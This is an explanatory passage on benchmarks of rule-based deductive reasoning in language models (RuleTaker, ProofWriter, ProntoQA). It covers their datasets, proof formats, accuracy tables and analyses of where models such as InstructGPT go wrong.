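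Other models learned the task less well. BERT, an earlier language model similar to RoBERTa, reached 95.3% on the deepest set after training to depth 3. ESIM, an older network not pretrained on large amounts of text, reached 79.6%. A simple model that Clark and colleagues included to check that the questions were not trivial scored 57.4%.

*GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023; since updated), a collection of reasoning tests, reports that DeepSeek R1 answered about 75% of RuleTaker's development questions correctly when prompted without solved examples. R1 is far more capable than RoBERTa, but it did not have RoBERTa's 70,000 solved examples from which to learn the closed-world convention.

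### Removing a sentence that the proof needs

A model could give the right answer without using the premises that justify it. To test for this, Clark and colleagues deleted sentences from the theories and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If "Big people are rough" is deleted from the theory about Bob, nothing proves that he is rough or green, and the right answer to "Bob is green" changes from true to false. If the deleted sentence is "Dave is rough", the answer should stay the same.

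The RuleTaker paper used the model trained to depth 5 and the 5,904 provable statements from theories without "not". It left out theories with "not" because deleting a sentence from one can make a statement true. Deleting each sentence in turn gave 113,978 altered questions. In 20,746 of them, every proof of the statement needed the deleted sentence.

When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer more than 99% of the time. When the sentence was needed for the proof, the model changed its answer from true to false only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, it still called the statement true even though it could no longer be proved. Accuracy over all the altered questions was still 96.3%, mostly because more than four fifths of the deleted sentences were irrelevant.

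When deleting a sentence changed the model's answer, that sentence was part of a proof about 98% of the time. For over 70% of the provable statements, the sentences whose deletion changed the answer were exactly the ones the proof needed.

In one failure, the model correctly judged "The squirrel is green" to be true, but its answer did not depend on the whole proof, which has five premises. The lion eats the squirrel, so the lion is rough, and rough things are young. The lion also sees the squirrel, and if something young sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green. Removing either of two premises changed the model's answer, but removing any of the other three did not. Removing an irrelevant rule also changed it.

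### Hand-written rules, paraphrases and random words

The tests so far use theories generated by the same program as the training data. Clark and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on two small groups of hand-written rules. The first, Birds, is a well-known logic puzzle in which a bird that is not abnormal can fly, ostriches are abnormal birds, and wounded birds are abnormal. Arthur is a bird and nothing shows that he is abnormal, so under negation as failure he can fly. The model trained to depth 5 got one of 40 questions wrong in one wording of the puzzle and none in the other.

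The second group, Electricity, has four sets of 5 to 12 rules about circuits, for example that a light bulb glows if a current runs through it. The model scored 96.9%, 98.3% and 91.8% on the first three sets but only 76.7% on Electricity4, which has the most rules. Models trained to shallower depths did better on this set, and the one trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%.

Clark and colleagues traced almost all the failures to statements that are the conclusion of a rule whose conditions do not hold. The errors were especially common when the subject of the conclusion was not the subject of any condition. In "If a current runs through a bell then the bell is ringing", the condition is about a current and the conclusion is about a bell. The program that writes the training rules very rarely produces examples like this, so a model trained on 70,000 questions could score 99% and still have this gap.

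The model trained to depth 0 scored 91.9% on Electricity4, although it had learned only to look for statements in the premises. Most questions in this set must therefore be answerable that way, so a high score on it is weak evidence of deduction. Better training did improve on the 76.7%. Saha and colleagues reached 84.8% by also training on proofs, and a version of ProofWriter that derives one conclusion at a time reached 97.1%.

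ParaRules tests whether the models can handle less regular English. Crowd workers reworded the facts and rules, so that "Alan is blue" might become part of "Alan, who is round, red, kind, and also green, tends to be rather blue". The model trained to depth 5 scored 66.6% on these questions, with 85.8% at depth 0, where it only had to recognise a reworded fact, and 25.4% at depth 4. The low score at depth 4 fits the earlier pattern, because most statements at that depth are provable, but a model that misses one reworded premise finds no proof and answers "false".

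Clark and colleagues then trained a model on both the template questions up to depth 3 and the paraphrased ones. It scored 98.8% on unseen paraphrases, so it had learned to handle varied wording. It scored 90.1% at depth 4, but on only 142 questions. The labels are also open to some doubt, because they treat "Charlie has green teeth" as meaning "Charlie is green", an inference that Clark and colleagues concede is not strictly valid. To get full marks, a model has to interpret language less strictly than a formal reasoner would.

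In the last test, Clark and colleagues replaced each word in the depth-3 set with a random word, using the same replacement every time that word appeared. The sentences became ungrammatical but kept their logical pattern, and RoBERTa trained on this version scored 83.3%, compared with 99.3% on the original. The 16-point drop suggests that its earlier training on ordinary text helped. But 83.3% is far above chance, so the model could learn much of the task from the patterns alone.

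### Imitating a formal reasoner

Clark and colleagues leave open whether their models reason and what reasoning would mean for a neural network. The models don't write out any reasoning, so the evidence has to come from how their answers change when the question changes.

The strongest evidence for reasoning is the model's success at depth 5 after training to depth 3. A model that had only memorised theories or learned which words go with which answers would be unlikely to manage this on new theories. Clark and colleagues also give an anecdotal example. When the theory said that metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, plastic is an insulator and nails are plastic, the model answered that a nail does not conduct electricity. When the theory said instead that plastic is a metal, the model answered that a nail does. In this case it followed the premises over what its training text would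 suggest.

The models match a formal reasoner's answers closely on theories like those they trained on, but less reliably elsewhere. Unlike a formal reasoner, they made mistakes on the deletion test, and their scores on Electricity4 depended on the depth of their training examples. Clark and colleagues warn of such blind spots and suggest generating training theories that are deliberately hard for a partly trained model. The program's random theories are rarely hard. When Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) built difficult ones in the same style for *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, models that scored 97% to 99% on RuleTaker scored only 58% to 60%.

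## ProofWriter: proofs that state their intermediate conclusions

RuleTaker's models return only an answer, so Clark and colleagues had to delete premises one at a time to find out which ones an answer depended on. If a model writes out its proof, researchers can check the proof directly. Tafjord and colleagues built a dataset and several models for this purpose and called all of them ProofWriter. Many later papers test other models on the ProofWriter dataset, and their scores can be mistaken for those of the ProofWriter models.

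### What the dataset adds to RuleTaker

The dataset keeps RuleTaker's random facts and rules and its template English. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the theories that contain "not" because they had other faults besides circular rules. Some stated negative facts such as "Bob is not red", which are redundant under the closed-world assumption. Others had rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". That rule has no positive condition to narrow down whom to test, so a reasoner would have to check everyone in the theory.

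The open-world version keeps negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, because they add information in that setting. It also treats "not" in a condition more strictly, so Erin meets the condition "not kind" only if the premises establish that she is not kind.

ProofWriter provides all the correct proofs of the answer to each provable question. It also provides all the proofs of every statement that follows from each theory, including statements not used in any question. Researchers can therefore test whether a model finds every consequence of a theory, as well as whether it answers a given question.

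### One question under both assumptions

The following theory of eight sentences is based on the one in which Charlie is quiet. Charlie is big, Charlie is blue, Erin is young, and Dave is white. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, people who are big and young are quiet, and anyone who is young but not kind is big.

The question is whether Erin is quiet. Under the closed-world assumption, she counts as not kind, because only the rule about blue people could make her kind and nothing shows that she is blue. She is young and not kind, so she is big, and because she is big and young, she is quiet. The answer is True, with a two-step proof.

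Under the open-world assumption, the lack of a proof that Erin is kind doesn't show that she isn't, so the rule about people who are not kind doesn't apply. No other rule could prove that she is big. The premises prove neither that she is quiet nor that she is not, so the answer is Unknown.

| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown |
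| Dave is quiet | False | Unknown |
| Dave is not quiet | True | Unknown |

For "Dave is quiet" to be False in the open world, the theory would need something like the rule "White people are not quiet".

With three equally common answers, guessing succeeds a third of the time instead of half. But a model that gives up on a proof too early will tend to answer "unknown", which is sometimes correct. Canoğlu and Qara (2026) observe in *Prove What You Can* that language models often derive correct intermediate facts, stop before reaching the statement in question and then call it uncertain. They prompted five recent models, mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper versions, with 225 open-world questions from the ProofWriter dataset. Accuracy with a chain of thought averaged 87.0%, ranging from 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 96.0% for GPT-5 Nano. When the same models only translated the questions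 into formulas and a theorem prover did the deduction, the average was 97.2%, so most of the errors probably came from the deduction and not from misreading the English.

### Writing a proof as a line of text

A text model such as T5 can only produce a sequence of symbols, so Tafjord and colleagues flattened the proof diagram, with its arrows between facts and rules, into one line. The proof that Charlie is quiet becomes:

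`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

The line runs backwards from the conclusion. Its labels refer to numbered sentences in the question. "%" attaches a rule to the conclusion it yields, "#" introduces a rule whose support comes next, and "&" means that the rule needs both of the next two items. Rule 18 yields conclusion 1 (Charlie is quiet) from fact 5 (Charlie is big) and conclusion 2 (Charlie is young). Rule 12 yields conclusion 2 from conclusion 3 (Charlie is kind), and rule 11 yields conclusion 3 from fact 16 (Charlie is blue). A list after the line states the conclusions in words. If a closed-world proof relies on a missing fact, that fact also has its own label and sentence.

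When the statement is itself a given fact, its proof is just that fact's label. When no proof exists, the correct output is "None". "None" is the correct output for about two fifths of the questions in the deepest closed-world test set, and a model can score well on these by recognising that there is no proof to write. The scores at each depth are therefore more informative than the average.

PRover, the earlier system by Saha and colleagues, selects a proof from the given sentences instead of writing one. It is built on RoBERTa and has three parts, which predict the answer, how likely each fact and rule is to belong to the proof, and how likely each possible arrow between them is to belong to it. An optimisation program then picks the most probable set of arrows that forms a connected diagram. For Charlie, the diagram would link fact 16 to rule 11, rule 11 to rule 12, rule 12 to rule 18,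 and fact 5 to rule 18. It would not contain the intermediate conclusions "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young".

A reader can easily fill in those two statements, but other proofs are harder to follow. A PRover proof has one node for each rule, however often it applies the rule, so arrows can run in both directions between two rules. It also has a single node for all missing facts, so it doesn't show which facts it assumes to be false. In a ProofWriter proof, every rule application has its own conclusion in words, and a reader can check each step using only the sentences it cites.

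### The whole proof at once, or one inference at a time

Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 in two ways. The all-at-once model receives the theory and the question and writes the answer followed by the complete proof. If a training question had several proofs, the target proof was one of the shortest, chosen at random.

The stepwise model receives a theory without a question and writes one statement that follows by a single rule application, together with the sentences that support it. If nothing new follows, it writes "None". A theory that implies three statements supplies four training examples. In the first, the input is the theory alone and the target is the first statement. Each later example adds the previous target to the input, and the last has "None" as its target. The statements are in random order, except that each comes after any others its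 proof needs.

To answer a question, a program runs this model repeatedly. Given the eight sentences about Charlie, Erin and Dave under the closed-world assumption, the model might first write "Charlie is kind". The program adds that sentence to the theory and runs the model again, and the model might now write "Charlie is young" or "Erin is big". These three statements follow from the theory, as do "Charlie is quiet" and "Erin is quiet". If the model makes no mistakes, its first five outputs are these statements and its sixth is "None".

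The program looks for the question only after completing the list. "Charlie is quiet" is on the list, so the answer is True, and the program assembles the proof from the one-step proofs. Neither "Dave is quiet" nor "Dave is not quiet" is on the list, so the program answers False in the closed world and Unknown in the open world.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Tafjord and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it exactly matched a reference proof and the answer was also correct. They first compared the all-at-once model with PRover on the original RuleTaker questions. Both models had been trained on questions up to depth 5. The comparison ignored intermediate conclusions because PRover does not produce them. The figures are percentages.

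| Depth | PRover, answers | ProofWriter, answers | PRover, proofs | ProofWriter, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 72.4 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 86.4 |

The two models' answers are equally accurate at depth 5, and depth has almost no effect on the answer accuracy of either. Their proof accuracy, however, differs by 21 points and falls steadily with depth. Exact matching understates PRover's performance, since on average PRover got 6 of the 7 arrows in a depth-5 proof right. When it chose the wrong sentences, it more often left some out than added extra ones.

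Models also need less training data to answer correctly than to produce correct proofs. When Saha and colleagues increased PRover's training set from 30,000 examples to the full 70,000, answer accuracy rose only from 97.8% to 99.3%, while the share of questions with both a correct answer and a correct proof rose from 72.4% to 87.1%.

The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy widens when the proofs are longer than those in training. In the next table, both ProofWriter models were trained on questions up to depth 3 and tested on the deepest closed-world set.

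| Depth | All at once, answers | Stepwise, answers | All at once, proofs | Stepwise, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

At depth 5, the all-at-once model has to write a longer proof than any it trained on. The stepwise model still makes one inference at a time, from a theory that has grown by a few sentences. Its training probably also included some longer derivations, because a few theories in the depth-3 set have consequences as deep as 7, although the questions stop at 3. On the hand-written rules about birds and circuits, the stepwise method also got more proofs right, 97.0% against 84.5% for the all-at-once model.

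The stepwise proofs are slightly worse at depths 1 to 3. In the open-world version, the gap is smaller at depths 1 and 2 and reverses at depth 3, so steps that depend on a missing fact may cause part of the difference.

A T5 model with 770 million parameters did better than the larger one on depth-5 answers but worse on proofs. Using the all-at-once method and trained on questions up to depth 3, it got 92.3% of answers and 12.4% of proofs right under the closed-world assumption, compared with 72.9% and 27.4% for the larger model.

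These figures don't show how wrong the failed proofs were, because a single bad link is enough to fail one. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a better idea in *LAMBADA*. They read the chain-of-thought reasoning of Google's PaLM, a prompted model, on 50 depth-5 questions from the ProofWriter dataset that it had answered correctly. The reasoning was correct in only 28% of cases. In 48%, PaLM had made up facts or rules, which mostly gave it a shortcut to the right answer. Exact matching cannot explain this result, because a human reader can accept any valid argument.

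### Matching a proof against all the correct ones

Exact matching is fair only if the references include every correct proof, since a model could otherwise lose marks for a valid alternative. ProofWriter could list every proof because its theories are small, although a few questions have more than 3,000.

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, found more than one correct proof for up to 13% of the questions in RuleTaker's sets. They argued that a model should learn to produce all the correct proofs for a question, since each gives a different reason for the answer. When they trained PRover on each proof as a separate example, only 34% of the proofs it produced were right. Training on the whole set of proofs together gave much better results.

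In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) examined how much the alternative proofs of a question have in common. In a sample of 300 depth-5 questions from the ProofWriter dataset, the smallest proof had an average of 5.05 steps, of which 4.74 appeared in every possible proof. Most alternatives therefore differ only slightly from the smallest proof or add extra steps.

The average of 5.05 steps also shows that depth-5 proofs in ProofWriter are almost always chains of five steps. If a proof joins two conclusions derived independently of each other, at least one step lies off its longest path, so a depth-5 proof of this kind has at least six steps. At most about one question in twenty in the sample can therefore require such a join.

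Besides the length of the chain, the main difficulty is finding the right sentences, since 85% to 90% of the facts in a theory go unused. The chains vary little. Juran and colleagues found only 42 different combinations of rule types among the steps required to answer depth-5 questions.

### In what sense the stepwise proofs are faithful

A proof is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The all-at-once model writes its answer before its proof, and nothing forces the two to agree. Tafjord and colleagues therefore tested each proof step by giving the model only the sentences that the step cites and asking whether the stated conclusion follows.

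When the model had trained to depth 5, almost every correct proof passed the test. When it had trained only to depth 3, 27.4% of the depth-5 questions had a proof that was correct by exact matching, but only half of these proofs, covering 13.8% of the questions, also passed. The other half cited the right sentences in the right arrangement but misstated at least one intermediate conclusion.

The stepwise method avoids this problem because the answer comes from the list of derived statements. If "Charlie is young" appears in the proof that he is quiet, the model generated that sentence before it generated the conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful for this reason.

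Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, object that this does not show what happens within a step. The stepwise model generates each conclusion before the sentences that supposedly support it, and it has the whole theory as input. Given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", it correctly generated "Chris is quiet". After the researchers added "Steve is blue", it generated "Dave is quiet" and cited the same two sentences. That theory doesn't mention Dave, though the name is common in the training data.

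A larger test suggests that names did affect performance. Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names in the depth-3 theories with new ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. The stepwise model's accuracy at depth 3 fell from 99.7% to 72.7% on answers and from 99.1% to 67.8% on proofs. Replacing the adjectives lowered answer accuracy only to 93.9%.

Their own system, FaiRR, splits each inference between three models. One selects a rule, the next selects facts to go with it, and the last writes the conclusion from only those sentences, so nothing else in the theory can affect it. With new names, FaiRR still answered 89.8% of depth-3 questions correctly. But it often stops too soon on longer proofs. After training up to depth 3, it got 68.1% of open-world proofs right at depth 5, compared with 82.3% for a stepwise ProofWriter.

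### The cost of deriving everything

One theory in the ProofWriter paper has 20 sentences about animals, and the question is whether the lion is not nice. The tiger chases the lion, and anything that chases the lion is big, so the tiger is big. Big things visit the dog, so the tiger visits the dog. Anything that chases the lion and visits the dog also chases the dog, and anything that chases the dog is not red, so the tiger is not red. The lion visits the tiger, and anything that visits the tiger is not nice if the tiger is not red, so the lion is not nice.

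The proof has five conclusions, but the theory implies nine. The other four are about the dog and are irrelevant to the lion. The stepwise model has to derive all nine and then write "None" before the program can answer any question, even one whose answer is among the premises. The input also grows with each conclusion, and T5 accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default.

Sanyal and colleagues found that the stepwise model took about an hour to answer the questions at each depth they measured, from 0 to 4. FaiRR, which uses the question when selecting rules and facts, was 3.5 times faster on average, and fastest on the shallow questions.

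However, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) explain in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* that a model that can see the statement to be proved tends to make up invalid steps that lead to it. Hiding the statement makes the steps more likely to be valid, but many are irrelevant. Their system shows the model the statement and uses a separately trained verifier to score each step on whether the conclusion follows from its premises. A proof's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. Without the verifier, the system failed completely on RuleTaker, which supports hiding the statement when nothing else checks the steps.

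The system by Kazemi and colleagues instead searches backwards from the statement. At depth 5, it made 11.8 times fewer calls to the language model than Selection-Inference, a forward method that also takes the goal into account.

Exhaustive derivation is useful for finding everything a theory implies. The stepwise model produced exactly the right list of implications for 93.9% of the deepest closed-world theories, compared with 44.6% for a model trained to write the whole list at once.

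### Finding a missing fact

ProofWriter also tests a limited form of abduction, which is reasoning from a statement to something that would explain it. Given an open-world theory and a statement the theory doesn't prove, the model has to list every fact that would make the statement provable if added alone. In the theory about Charlie, Erin and Dave, "Erin is quiet" becomes provable if we add either "Erin is big" or "Erin is not kind". No single added fact makes "Dave is quiet" provable.

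A model trained on this task gave exactly the right set of facts for 93.5% of the questions built from the deepest theories. It found 98.7% of the missing facts that complete a one-step proof but only 78.1% of those that complete a proof of depth 5.

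## ProntoQA: checking each step and each choice of step

When a ProofWriter proof matches none of the reference proofs, the score does not show where the proof went wrong. Saparov and He built ProntoQA to find where a model's reasoning fails. Their program reads each sentence of a model's chain of thought, translates it into logic, and checks whether it follows from what came before and whether it helps answer the question. This works because the questions use very simple English and each has exactly one proof. The name is short for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering", where an ontology is a set of categories and the relations between them.

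### A walk up a hierarchy of invented creatures

The generator builds a chain of categories in which each belongs to the next, as cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. It also gives categories properties, such as being warm-blooded. It then puts a named individual in a random category and moves up the chain, adding one proof step for each move, until the proof has the required length. The last step can assign the individual either a category or a property.

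A small grammar turns each link and property into a sentence like "Every cat is a carnivore" or "Cats are carnivores". Half the time the question states the conclusion of the proof, and the answer is "true"; otherwise it states the opposite, and the answer is "false". The premises therefore always prove or disprove the statement, so the choice between closed-world and open-world assumptions doesn't affect the answer.

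One question from the paper asks whether Alex is hot. It has nine categories, and each belongs to the next:

jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Eight sentences give these links, and eight more give a property to every category except the last. For example, zumpuses are feisty and dumpuses are not hot. Another sentence makes Alex a zumpus. The five-step proof goes from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, and then to the conclusion that Alex is not hot, so the answer is "false".

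### Why yumpuses are hot

The question about Alex also includes the sentence "Every yumpus is hot." Yumpuses have no link to any other category, and Alex is not one of them.

Saparov and He added this kind of distractor after they found that InstructGPT could predict the answers almost perfectly when it was absent. In the earlier version, exactly one sentence mentioned the property in the question. If the only sentence about heat stated that dumpuses are not hot, a model could answer "false" without working out whether Alex was a dumpus. The distractor gives the opposite property to an unconnected category, so two sentences now mention "hot" and point to different answers.

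The distractor removes this shortcut but not all others. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes a word-counting trick that solves every question in a version of ProntoQA with side branches.

### Hops, sentence order and three kinds of world

Saparov and He varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5), the order of the premises and the kind of world the premises describe.

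The bottom-up order lists the premises in the order the proof uses them, and the top-down order reverses this. Alex's question uses the top-down order, and its proof uses the rules in the twelfth, ninth, seventh, fifth and fourth sentences, in that order. The code for *PrOntoQA-OOD*, a later extension of the benchmark, also offers a random order.

The worlds differ in how they relate to what a model already knows:

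- A fictional world uses invented categories such as "wumpus".
- A true world uses real categories in real relations, which the generator takes from three hierarchies that Saparov and He wrote by hand.
- A false world uses real words in random relations, so it may contain a premise like "All mammals are cats".

If a model only applied the rules in the question, it would do equally well in all three.

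### How the program grades a sentence

The program keeps a list of the statements the model has established so far. When the model writes a new sentence about an individual, the program looks for a rule that would yield it and then tries to prove that rule's condition in the same way. It counts the deductions this takes, and stating a premise counts as one. If the model writes a new general rule, the program checks whether a path of given rules connects its condition to its conclusion.

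Each step then gets a grade on three scales.

*Validity* is whether the step follows. A strictly valid step needs only the kinds of deduction used in the reference proof, namely stating a premise and applying modus ponens. A broadly valid step needs another sound kind of deduction, such as combining "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". Any other step is invalid.

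*Atomicity* concerns the size of the step. An atomic step uses exactly one deduction, and a non-atomic step leaves something out.

*Usefulness* concerns whether the step leads toward the goal. A step is misleading if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not. Saparov and He call every other step "correct".

They call a step canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct. Their four measures of proof accuracy differ in which steps they accept. Strict proof accuracy accepts only canonical steps. "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts strictly valid steps that skip intermediate steps. Broad proof accuracy accepts canonical and broadly valid steps, and valid proof accuracy accepts all of these. The examples below come from the question of whether Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous.

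| Kind of step | Example | How the measures treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Having written that Fae is a carnivore and that carnivores are not herbivorous, the model concludes that Fae is not herbivorous | All four accept it |
| Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | Having written that Fae is a carnivore and that carnivores are mammals, the model concludes that Fae is a mammal | Harmless if the model still completes the proof |
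| Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | The model goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" without stating the rule | "Skip" and valid accept it |
| Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading | The model goes from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" without stating the rule | Harmless if the model still completes the proof |
| Broadly valid, correct | The model combines two rules into "Every cat is not herbivorous" | Broad and valid accept it |
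| Broadly valid, misleading | The model combines two rules into "Every cat is a mammal" | Harmless if the model still completes the proof |
| Invalid | The model writes "Every carnivore is a cat" | None accepts it |

Even the strict measure allows detours, because it requires only that the model's answer contain the whole reference proof in a workable order. A model that reasons about mammals before returning to carnivores can still get full marks.

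Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted this scheme in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*. They kept validity and atomicity, and used a language model as the grader, which let them grade freer English. They replaced usefulness with "relevance", which requires only that a later step use the conclusion. Relevance needs no reference proof, but it can miss wrong turns. For example, if a model takes a wrong turn by concluding that Fae is a mammal, and then uses that to conclude that Fae is a vertebrate, the wrong turn counts as relevant.

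### What the 2022 models got right and wrong

Saparov and He tested the original GPT-3 and five versions of InstructGPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each, so the margin of error on each score is at most about five percentage points.

Only the second version of the largest InstructGPT did better than chance. Saparov and He suggest that the ability may emerge only in large models, but the first version had the same number of parameters and did no better than GPT-3. They could not establish why the second version did better. The results below are for the second version.

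The model's individual steps were mostly sound, with 93.2% strictly valid on 5-hop questions about fictional worlds. This figure is approximate, because the paper also gives 93.2% as the share of canonical steps, and the shares it reports for the different kinds of step add up to more than 100%.

The model handled 1-hop and 3-hop questions well, but on 5-hop questions with the premises in top-down order it produced a valid proof only 54.5% of the time. This is still much better than guessing, which gets half of the true-or-false answers right but doesn't produce a valid five-step proof, so Saparov and He are speaking loosely when they describe the result as a fall to chance.

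These two results are compatible because a long proof gives the model several chances to go wrong, and a valid step can be the wrong one to take. Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof. In the largest model, this was most often a strictly valid, atomic, misleading step. Smaller models more often began with an invalid step or one that left something out. As the models grew, they made fewer invalid inferences, and choosing the wrong valid step became the main source of error.

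InstructGPT sometimes returned to the reference proof after a misleading step, but the more steps it had taken away from that proof, the less likely it was to return.

### Real knowledge helped, and false premises did little harm

InstructGPT did considerably better in true worlds, and its accuracy there did not fall from 3 to 5 hops. Saparov and He think it used its background knowledge to skip steps. In a true world, a model can conclude that a cat is a mammal without going through "carnivore".

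The model did only slightly worse in false worlds than in fictional ones. It reasoned from "All mammals are cats" about as well as from a sentence about wumpuses, even though its training text contradicts the first. Most of the difference between worlds arose because the model could use real knowledge in the true ones, so its score there overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar subject. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, however, because all the true worlds come from three fixed hierarchies and the generator makes the others at random.

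Other tests have found *content effects* in language models, meaning that subject matter influences judgments that should depend only on logical form. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), earlier studies found that models, like people, tend to accept plausible conclusions as valid, whether or not they follow from the premises. ProntoQA is not well suited to measuring this tendency, because it asks whether a conclusion is true given the premises and never presents a plausible conclusion that the premises leave open.

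Researchers were still measuring content effects in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) addresses a competition task with 960 syllogisms (short arguments with two premises), each labeled as valid or invalid and as believable or unbelievable. The task's score is a system's accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect. The score equals the accuracy only if believability makes no difference to the system's answers.

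### How Alex became feisty

InstructGPT's answer about Alex shows how one badly chosen step can ruin a proof. The model correctly concluded that Alex was a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus, which left one step to go. It could then use either of two premises, that dumpuses are not hot or that they are vumpuses. The first would have finished the proof.

InstructGPT chose the second and concluded that Alex was a vumpus, which was valid but misleading. It then concluded, again validly, that Alex was a numpus. Numpuses are at the top of the hierarchy, so there was no further link to follow.

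Instead of going back to dumpuses, the model made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses. Jompuses are at the bottom of the hierarchy, so the model started to climb again. It concluded that Alex was a jompus, a rompus and a zumpus, which the question had already stated. It then used the property of zumpuses to conclude that Alex was feisty, which has nothing to do with whether Alex is hot, and answered "true".

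Saparov and He mark only one step in the answer as misleading, "Alex is a vumpus", and it is the decisive error. The made-up rule is invalid, but it came later, when the model had already missed its chance to finish. "Alex is a numpus" was no more useful, but it does not count as misleading because it starts from a statement outside the reference proof. The share of canonical steps can therefore make the reasoning look better than it is.

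### More attempts and examples of searching

The main experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. This could cause wrong turns, because the most probable next sentence may not belong to the most probable complete proof. Saparov and He tested this explanation with self-consistency. For each of 100 questions, they sampled 40 chains of thought, grouped those with the same logical steps, and chose the group with the highest combined score. Valid proof accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.545 for greedy decoding.

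They also found that, on questions it got wrong, the model gave higher probabilities to the wrong proof than to the right one. One question asks whether Polly is angry. In a correct sample, the model concluded that Polly is a yumpus and used the premise that yumpuses are angry. The sample's tokens had an average probability of about 95.4%. In an incorrect sample, the model continued from yumpuses to rompuses, made up a rule that rompuses are not angry, and answered "false", with an average token probability of about 97.8%. A better search for the most probable answer would therefore not have helped. This weakens the suggestion in the paper's conclusion to search over several likely next steps for better proofs.

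In another experiment, Saparov and He changed the solved examples in the prompt to show a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then goes back to try another. They hoped the model would learn to recover from wrong turns. Valid proof accuracy was 0.55, again almost the same as 0.545.

Both experiments used only 100 questions, so their margin of error is about ten percentage points. They rule out a large improvement from these methods but not a small one.

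### Label accuracy as a stand-in for proof accuracy

Checking every step takes more work than checking the answer, and on most benchmarks it can't be automated. Saparov and He therefore compared label accuracy with each of the four proof measures across their 48 experiments. Label accuracy was only weakly related to strict and broad proof accuracy. It was much more closely related to "skip" proof accuracy and most closely related to valid proof accuracy, the most permissive measure.

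The likely reason is that InstructGPT often left out steps, as people do when they explain their reasoning. Such a proof counts as wrong under the strict and broad measures even when its conclusion follows. Saparov and He conclude that GPT-3 used its reasoning to reach its answers and that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability on these questions.

This conclusion depends on the distractor, since without it InstructGPT got nearly all the labels right in another way. It also rests on averages for whole experiments, so it doesn't show that any particular right answer came with a sound proof. On the ProofWriter dataset, by contrast, most of the right answers that Kazemi and colleagues checked came with faulty reasoning. Models also often gave wrong proofs for correct labels on *BoardgameQA* (2023), a benchmark with contradictory premises.

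Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters to answer ProntoQA questions without writing any steps. It got 99.8% of the labels right but produced no written proof to grade. The agreement that Saparov and He found between label accuracy and proof accuracy is therefore good evidence about prompted models from 2022 on the original questions, and much weaker evidence about other models or tests.

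### Was InstructGPT a greedy reasoner?

In computer science, a greedy method takes whatever step looks best at the moment without considering what comes later. The title *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* suggests that the models fail because they don't look far enough ahead, which is a broader claim than the data support.

A greedy method could solve every question like the one about Alex. At each category, it would check whether that category has the property in the question. If so, it would state the property and stop. Otherwise, it would move up one category. It would never need to look more than one step ahead. When InstructGPT reached "dumpus", the premise that dumpuses are not hot contained the word "hot" from the question, but the model still moved up. It failed to compare the available steps with the goal.

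InstructGPT may also have been continuing a pattern, since it had already moved up four times in a row by that point. It made the same mistake in the incorrect answers about Polly. The pattern cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the model usually stopped at the right place in shorter proofs.

The order of the sentences may also have contributed. In Alex's question, the premise that dumpuses are vumpuses comes just before the premise that dumpuses are not hot. In the bottom-up question about Fae, the premise that carnivores are not herbivorous comes before the premise that carnivores are mammals. Reversing the order therefore changes both which option the model reads first and the direction in which it has to look for the next rule. Saparov and He attribute the difficulty to the direction, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

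In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested whether such surface features influence models on arithmetic problems with several steps. They offered models a choice between a useful premise and a distractor that shared a name with the question or came first in the text. The models chose the distractor more often when they were further from the answer, most clearly in the case of PaLM 2 and GPT-4. This fits the idea that models can plan only a few steps ahead, but it doesn't explain the error about Alex, which InstructGPT made one step from the end.

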